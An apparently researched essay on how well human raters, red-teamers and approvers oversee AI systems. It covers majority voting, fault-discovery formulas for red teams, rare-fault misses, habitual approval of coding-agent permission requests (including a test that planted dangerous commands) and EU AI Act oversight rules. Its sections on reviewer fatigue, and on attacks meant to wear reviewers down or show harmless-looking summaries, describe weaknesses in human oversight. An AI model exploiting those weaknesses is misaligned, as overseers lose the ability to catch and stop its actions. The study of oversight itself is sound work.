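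This would be expected if practice mostly removed mistakes made by only one or two raters. If a new rater misreads a sentence but four colleagues read it correctly, the majority verdict is still right. When the new rater learns to read more carefully, individual accuracy rises but the verdict stays the same. The mistakes that remain after practice are more likely to be shared by most raters. In the third wave, voting added only 3.1 points to individual accuracy, while a majority vote of three raters who were each 82.7% accurate and erred independently would have reached 92%. Errors in the reference labels could also lower the measured accuracy of both individuals and majorities.

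One practiced rater can be a good substitute for several new ones. In the third wave, an individual rater was more accurate than the first-wave majority if that majority scored 80.6%, but two points less accurate if it scored 84.7%. The practiced rater also cost less per sentence. At the first wave's average speed, 5.5 ratings took about 13 minutes of paid work, while one third-wave rating took less than five minutes, based on an average that includes people who had AI help. This comparison excludes the cost of the practice, and the third wave may have attracted better raters.

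Voting helped most with hard sentences. In the extra round before the third wave, raters who saw the AI fact-checker's search results and quotations were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 hard sentences, but their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. So even if 75% is close to the limit for one person on these sentences, a group can do better by voting.

Jain and colleagues used those majorities for the hard sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, and reached 91.3% accuracy overall. The AI alone scored 87.7%. The same method with unaided raters scored 89.3% in the first wave and 90.3% in the third, only 0.6 points more than with one third-wave rater per hard sentence. That gain implies that the third-wave majority got about 78% of the hard sentences right. Individual raters in the third wave were almost as accurate as those in the extra round, so the extra round's lead probably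 came partly from having more ratings per sentence.

A company can get the same result as a majority vote of three for less money by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. With independent raters at 75.1% accuracy, this takes about 2.4 ratings per item instead of 3. If the raters' errors are correlated, they disagree less often, so the cost is even lower, but nobody will check a wrong answer that the first two raters agree on.

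### Letting judges talk to each other

Keeping raters apart seems to help voting, which works best when people make different mistakes, but it also stops them from sharing what they know. The best evidence on this choice comes from forecasting. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned participants in the Good Judgment Project to different ways of working. Over two years, participants gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

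In the first year, some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the forecasts of others in their group, and some worked in online teams of up to 25, where they could share news articles and criticize one another's reasoning. Team members were the most accurate, followed by people who could only see their group's forecasts, then people who saw nothing. In the second year, teams of at most 15 members again did better than people working alone.

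Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible. For a yes-or-no question, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. In the first year, forecasters without probability or scenario training scored 0.44 alone and 0.42 in teams during a question's first week. By the last week, they scored 0.31 alone and 0.22 in teams. Teams may have needed time to find and share information, although in the second year they already had a clear lead in a question's first week.

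Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, which fits this explanation. But the correlation was weak, at around 0.2, and the most interested people may have both written more and been more accurate. Teams also got extra instruction in how to explain forecasts and offer constructive criticism, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of talking. Few people dropped out (7% in the first year and 3% in the second), so the departure of weak forecasters is unlikely to explain much of the teams' advantage.

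Mellers and colleagues also put the 60 best performers from the first year into five teams of 12. In the last week of a question, these superforecasters scored 0.07, compared with 0.16 for regular teams. They also updated their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6. No comparable group of top forecasters worked alone, so it's hard to say how much of their success came from working together. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) again lists working in teams that shared information among the main predictors of accuracy, but it covers the same tournament, so it isn't separate confirmation.

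The tournament doesn't show which team size is best, because nobody randomly varied it. It also doesn't show how much voting among teammates would add, because the scores above are for individual members. A team can make each member more accurate while making their remaining errors more alike, so averaging 15 teammates' forecasts might add less than averaging the forecasts of 15 people who had never met.

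A good team can still be wrong as a group. In one case, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which evidently counted. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. Discussion did not help the teams anticipate the death, though their lower forecast may have been reasonable because such deaths were rare.

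Raters probably benefit most from discussion when they have evidence to share. A fact-checker who finds the original court ruling can save four colleagues from relying on an inaccurate news report. If raters are judging only whether an answer sounds trustworthy, they have less to share, and the most confident person may win over the rest. That may have happened in the Setswana labeling project, where agreement was highest when the students labeled tweets at the same time, possibly in the same room.

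A company can get most of both benefits by having raters record independent verdicts, then discuss the disputed items and record a second verdict on each. If it knows the right answers for some of those items, it can also check whether discussion improves the labels or only makes the raters agree.

### How many faults a group finds

The standard formula for adding people to a search comes from software design. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analyzed tests of 11 interfaces, such as a word processor and a telephone banking system. In some tests, ordinary users tried the software while an experimenter watched for difficulties. In others, evaluators inspected it themselves. The number of different problems that a group found closely followed this curve:

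found = N(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

*N* is the total number of problems, *n* is the number of people, and *p* is the chance that one person finds a given problem. The chance that one person misses it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* people miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected number of problems found by at least one person is therefore *N*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

Across the studies, *p* averaged 0.31. At that rate, five people find about 84% of the problems, and the next five add only about 13 percentage points. AI faults can be much harder to find. If each red-teamer has only a 2% chance of finding a given fault, five people find about 10% of the faults and fifty find about 64%. Reaching 84% would take 92 people. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure for a large AI model.

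The number of evaluators should depend on how much harm a missed fault could do. For a medium-sized software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that four evaluators gave the most benefit per dollar, but that it was worth paying for up to 16. If a missed fault could help someone make a weapon, a developer would have good reason to use many more.

The formula is too optimistic because it treats every fault as equally easy to find. Suppose half of a model's faults are obvious, with a 60% chance that any one person finds them, and the other half are subtle, with a 2% chance. The average is still 31%, but five people would find only 54% of the faults. Twenty would find 67%, while the formula predicts more than 99%. The group's progress would seem to have nearly stopped with a third of the faults still unfound.

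Expertise can raise *p*, as separate groups of evaluators showed when they inspected the same banking system:

| Evaluators | Chance that one person finds a given problem | Share found by five people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists | 0.21 | 69% |
| Usability specialists | 0.38 | 91% |
| Specialists who also knew this kind of interface | 0.58 | 99% |

By this formula, two people with both kinds of expertise find about as much as seven non-specialists. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) also reports that specialists did better than non-specialists, and that "double experts", who had both kinds of expertise, did better still. The table may overstate how well the non-specialists did, because each group's share is based on the total implied by its own curve. The non-specialists' curve levels off at 12 problems, while both specialist curves level off at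 16. A manager who had hired only non-specialists might have stopped seeing new problems and concluded that the search was complete.

### Estimating what is still missing

Red-team managers rarely know *N*, but the overlap between people's findings offers a rough estimate. If few people find the same faults, there are probably many more to discover. With two people, Nielsen and Landauer's formulas become:

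p = 2 − (faults found by the pair ÷ average found by one person)

N = average found by one person ÷ p

If two red-teamers find 10 faults each and 17 different faults between them, *p* is 0.3 and the model has about 33 faults, of which they have found roughly half. An estimate from two people is very rough. In the usability studies, the typical spread of the estimates with four people was 21% of the number of known problems, and with six it was 9%.

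The estimate fails when everyone tries the same things. Suppose both red-teamers had read the same blog post about attacks and found the same 10 faults. Then *p* would be 1 and *N* would be 10, which would suggest that they had found everything, even though they may have missed every fault the post didn't mention. Adding more people who had read the same post would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

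### Why new people may help more than extra effort

The mix of people on a red team can matter more than the size of the team. Suppose a model has 100 faults, with 25 in each of four areas: coding, medicine, images and foreign languages. Each red-teamer has a 20% chance of finding any given fault in the area they try, and no chance of finding one elsewhere. If 12 people all work on coding, they find about 23 faults. Another 12 people working on coding would add fewer than two. But if the original 12 split up, three to an area, they find about 49 faults in total.

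Security researchers have much more data on what a larger team adds than AI red-teamers do. A bug bounty program pays outsiders who report faults in a company's software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 such programs on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then declined slowly. On the average curve, weekly discoveries fell to about a quarter of their first-week level after 32 weeks.

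Individuals also had diminishing returns within a program. A person's chance of finding a given number of bugs there fell by about 72% each time that number doubled. The total reward rose about 2.6-fold per doubling, which wasn't enough to make up for the lower chance. Across all programs together, the chance fell by only about half per doubling, so people could expect to earn more by moving on to new software. Each new program drew reports away from the older ones.

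Adding researchers brought no such decline. A program with twice as many researchers typically had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. Maillart and colleagues argue that each newcomer brings a different mix of skills and habits of thought, and so finds bugs that others miss. They think each person soon runs out of bugs they are suited to finding, because people can't easily change how they approach a problem. They advise spending money on recruiting people who are new to a program, rather than trying harder to keep those who have already done well there.

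The comparison can't show that doubling the researchers on one program would double its discoveries. Large, popular products probably have more bugs and also attract more people. If so, programs with more researchers could have more discoveries overall even if the discovery curve flattens for each product. Maillart and colleagues also had no record of how long anyone spent searching. Some people may have left for a better-paid program when they could easily have found more bugs.

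AI developers could still use the advice without losing their experienced red-teamers. When people stop finding new faults in one model, a manager could move them to another and bring in newcomers to attack the first. If the newcomers quickly find new kinds of fault, the first group had run out of ideas while the model still had faults to find. In Anthropic's early campaign, staff found kinds of attack that hundreds of crowdworkers had missed, which suggests that this can happen.

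Sharing information is harder to get right in a red team. If one person finds a weakness and tells the others, they can save hours and build on it, but they may also all try variations of the same attack. A bounty that rewards solutions nobody else has, like OpenAI's, encourages people to try something different but also to keep useful discoveries secret. One compromise would be to let people search alone at first and then show them the attacks their colleagues have tried.

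### Team sizes in practice

Most red-team exercises are fairly small. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers 38 exercises with human red-teamers and classifies 19 of them by size. Fifteen had fewer than 100 people, three had between 100 and 999, and one had at least 1,000. People worked individually in 14 exercises and in teams in five. One of the team exercises had 12 groups of three to five people. The review doesn't compare how many faults large and small groups found, so these figures show common practice but are little evidence of the best size.

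The time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, so a manager with 80 hours of testing time could hire 160 people for half an hour each or one person for two full-time weeks. If the model has many faults that are quick to find, the larger group will probably find more of them. But the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to break one system. If an attack takes seven hours to develop and everyone stops after 30 minutes, *p* is close to zero, and even 160 people will probably miss it.

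## Human checks on deployed AI systems

Experiments usually give raters plenty of faults to find. Half of the articles in Russell and colleagues' batches came from an AI model, and every pair in the Czech experiment contained one AI text. A deployed AI system is mostly right, so a checker may read hundreds of good outputs before meeting a bad one. The checker also often sees the AI's answer before forming their own, and has more to check as more people use the system. A rater who did well in training may do much worse under these conditions.

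### Rare faults

Suppose a rater checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the rater catches 80 faults, misses 20 and wrongly flags 990 sound outputs. More than nine in ten flags are wrong. If practice halves the false alarms, about six in seven flags are still wrong:

| Rater | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong | Accuracy |
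|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80 | 20 | 990 | 93% | 89.9% |
| Practiced, with half the false alarms | 80 | 20 | 495 | 86% | 94.9% |
| As skilled as the new rater, but reluctant to flag | 52 | 48 | 194 | 79% | 97.6% |
| Passes everything unread | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the flags to be right. Whoever handles the flags may therefore see little benefit from a large improvement in the rater's skill, and may start to ignore the flags. A second rater who checks only the flagged outputs can help. If that rater has the same error rates as the new rater and makes unrelated mistakes, 64 real faults and 99 false alarms remain flagged. The second rater also misses 16 faults that the first had caught.

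The reluctant rater in the table has the same d′ as the new rater, about 2.1, but a criterion of 1 instead of 0.2. The reluctant rater misses more than twice as many faults, yet has much higher accuracy. A company that tracked only accuracy would mistake the higher accuracy for learning.

People tend to become reluctant in this way when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

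Training doesn't prevent the effect, since radiologists and airport security officers show it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may explain only part of these figures, because the targets in these jobs may also be harder to see than those in the laboratory.

Some of the misses occur because people start to require stronger evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people catch fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, which is a separate problem from requiring stronger evidence. A rater who stops reading halfway through a long answer can't detect a fault in the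 second half, even if they are quick to flag the faults they see.

Attention can also fade over a session. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, may be weaker for raters. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older experiments used brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the person moves on. An AI's answer also stays on the screen, but the rater still has to understand it.

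In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were either rare (10%) or common (50%). They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If this holds for raters, further practice may do little to reduce these misses, because raters already know how to recognize the faults they miss.

The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback helped. This also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

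Adding more raters may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias, so a majority vote won't cancel it. A company can make faults seem more common by adding known faults to the queue. But raters may then flag more real outputs too, even though the real fault rate hasn't changed, so the company should measure false alarms before and after.

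### Approving what an AI agent does

Many AI agents ask the user's permission before they take actions such as editing files or running commands. The user then does a rater's job, perhaps hundreds of times a day, while trying to finish other work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that, with experience, users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

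This may be true of many users, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise as people turned off the requests, even if they stopped the agent no more often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching faults. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

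The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February, so reaching 750 sessions would have taken about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have wanted to give it more freedom from their first week.

Less checking can be sensible when a system has proved reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions may have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes, but they would also fall if people had stopped paying attention.

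The approval rate doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all of those, plus another 2% of requests by mistake, would approve 97%. A careless user who refuses 3% at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the dangerous requests.

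Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, a higher rate than for permission requests. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and it is easier to see what is at stake in them. But people can also reject a plan just because they want something else, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

In an Anthropic study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

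The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, or like a habit of approving that grows with each harmless request. But it's unclear from the published account whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command, and people who got through more than 50 requests may have been fast clickers all along. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most manual approvals with its own automated check, which gives it an interest in people doing badly. It published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their net detection rate is unknown, though it can't have been above 0.14.

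People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where the agent tried to do more than its task required. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40% of the overreaching ones. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but people seem able to notice many bad actions when they are looking at them. Other participants wrote permission rules in advance and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them for a decision. These may have been the more doubtful cases, so the gap doesn't show that writing rules made anyone less careful.

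Some permission requests don't contain enough information for anyone to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will do. Practice can't make up for missing information, but listing the files that a command will delete would help. All the reports involve something going wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval usually is.

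Tools that treat habitual approval as a sign of trust could make the problem worse. Some proposed tools would learn from a user's past approvals which actions no longer need permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving. A user who habitually clicks "approve" without reading would then train the tool to stop asking. An attacker could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

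Reviewers who have good reason to trust an AI system should still check some requests more carefully than others. They might approve a request to read a file in one second but spend a minute on a request to delete a database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore suggests tracking whether review time rises with the complexity of the work and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This last sign is ambiguous because reviewers also get faster as they learn, so checking whether they catch planted faults is a better test.

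### Experts who doubted the AI but kept their scores

Even experts who know that an AI system can be wrong miss many of its mistakes. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on 10 qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored each video on their own, then saw the scores and reasons given by EduPanel, an AI judge. They said how much they agreed with each and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not about the planted errors.

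The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a net detection rate of 0.34. The experts caught 55% of errors with a four-point gap and 29% of those with a two-point gap. They also noticed undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism.

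These rates may be better than the same experts would achieve in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues originally altered 34 of the 120 scores, more than a quarter. If the AI made one such error in a hundred, the low-prevalence effect suggests that the experts would catch a smaller share.

The experts rarely moved their own scores toward the planted errors. They revised 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and about a sixth of those revisions, or roughly 11 ratings, moved toward the error. Scoring before they saw the AI's score may have protected them, but this is untested because no group saw the AI's score first.

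The experts also revised only 17% of their ratings where the AI was about right. They often disagreed with an AI score and left their own unchanged. A company that looked only at revisions would learn little about which outputs the experts doubted. It would do better to ask the experts how much they agree with each AI score and have the most disputed scores reviewed again.

### More outputs than anyone can check

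People skilled at a task may start overseeing an AI system by redoing the task themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon found that they couldn't finish this way. One said they had "reverted to old habits" because the page looked like an exam.

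The graders then proposed checking only some answers. Several wanted to check those with zero or full marks, where they expected more AI errors. Others preferred borderline cases in which a student might unfairly fail. Some suggested whatever was easiest or most enjoyable to grade, which would do little to improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors each approach caught.

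Grading had taught these people to judge an answer, but not to choose which answers most needed judging. Overseers could practice that choice separately. A trainer could give them a batch of answers with known AI errors, then show them how many of the errors were in the answers they picked. Their selection should always include a small random sample, because the AI may also fail where nobody expects it to.

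The graders' problem will grow if AI systems produce more work each year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs for a proper review, and C is the reviewers' available time. When the left side is larger, reviewers must skip some outputs or hurry through them. Naito cites research on patent examiners showing what hurrying can do. After promotions that gave examiners less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

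If the work keeps growing at a compound rate, faster reviewers only postpone this problem. Suppose the workload grows by 30% a year and practice lets everyone review twice as fast with no loss of care. By Naito's formula, the extra speed offsets ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6, years of growth. Reviewers can't keep doubling their speed, because gains from practice shrink over time. The 30% growth rate is only an assumption. Naito also applies the argument to fields such as patent applications, where anyone can submit more work. A hospital that controls how many scans it takes may be able to keep up.

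### Losing skill through AI help

Skill can also decline if people stop using it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Four Polish clinics began using an AI system that highlights possible growths on live colonoscopy video. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the clinics adopted the system.

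In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less focused and less motivated when working without AI.

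Critics doubted that using AI had caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and the increase may have left doctors tired or rushed. The researchers also didn't randomly assign patients to AI-assisted colonoscopies, so the patients in the two unaided groups may have differed. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a lower detection rate doesn't prove that the doctors missed more.

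The AI-assisted colonoscopies are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also lower than the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. The AI should have helped them find more, so something else may have changed, such as the patients or the workload, though chance could explain this smaller gap. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change in habits, such as waiting for the AI to highlight something, seems more plausible and might be easier to reverse.

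A better study would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI and test everyone on the same recorded colonoscopies before and after. Companies could do the same with raters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between aided and unaided work. This could preserve their skill, and their unaided results would show any decline early.

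### When the AI improves and people don't

Human checkers can keep all their skill and still become less useful as AI improves. Forecasting is a recent example of AI catching up. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professional team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

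The gap between professional forecasters and bots can't show whether the forecasters got better, got worse or stayed the same. But forecasters get clear feedback, and Irving and Askell used them as their model for "superjudges." If bots can catch up with them within about a year, ordinary raters probably can't rely on practice to stay ahead.

A simple calculation shows how an unchanged rater can go from helping to doing harm. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions, and a rater reverses every answer they flag. If *e* is the AI's error rate, then

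change in accuracy = (*e* × sensitivity) − ((1 − *e*) × false-alarm rate)

A rater who catches 80% of an AI's errors and wrongly flags 10% of its correct answers would raise accuracy by 3.5 percentage points if the AI were wrong 15% of the time. If a new version were wrong only 5% of the time, the same rater would lower accuracy by 5.5 points. The rater helps only when the AI's error rate is above about 11%. If practice halved the rater's false alarms, that threshold would fall to about 6%. Practice therefore extends the period in which the rater helps, but an improving AI's error rate may still fall below the new threshold.

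The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, this rater corrects 80 wrong answers in every 10,000 and spoils 990 right ones. The rater's changes could still be worthwhile if an uncorrected error did more than about 12 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. A company can also have someone investigate each flag before changing anything, which takes time but spoils far fewer answers.

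AI help might let people keep up, and their unaided ceiling would matter little if they always had that help. EduPanel flagged a video on cell division that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, a mistake that all 12 experts had accepted. An expert can check such a mistake once it has been pointed out. On the scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, search results and quotations also helped raters at first, but not once they had more practice.

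But AI help can also hide how little the person adds. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time alone, and an AI assistant is right 95% of the time. If the rater accepts every answer the assistant gives, their score will rise from 80% to 95% even though they no longer check anything. The company would find this out only when the assistant made a mistake that mattered.

The EduPanel results have a milder version of this problem, because the person who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. Dong and colleagues count the experts' greater agreement with one another after seeing the AI's scores as separate evidence that it helped, but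 people who move toward the same suggestion will agree more whether or not it is right. A similar doubt applies to Meta's audited reviewers, whose labels stopped differing from the audit.

As in DeepMind's study, AI help is probably safer when it gives people evidence to check rather than a verdict. A company can test its own assistant by comparing people's accuracy with and without it on the items the assistant gets wrong.

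### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, meaning over-reliance on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

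Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum detection rate or requires a test with planted errors. A hospital could therefore train its overseers, record that they completed the course and still not know whether they catch 80% or 14% of the system's mistakes. Naito similarly criticizes Article 14 for presuming that reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve.

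These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date generally stay outside these rules unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system without meeting the new standard for the people who oversee it.

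The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It lets the European Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some products whose safety laws already give equal protection. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organizations using high-risk systems must still ensure that their overseers are competent.

A broader duty on staff knowledge already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Article 4 used to require organizations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy." Since July 2026, organizations have only had to take measures to help staff develop it, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.
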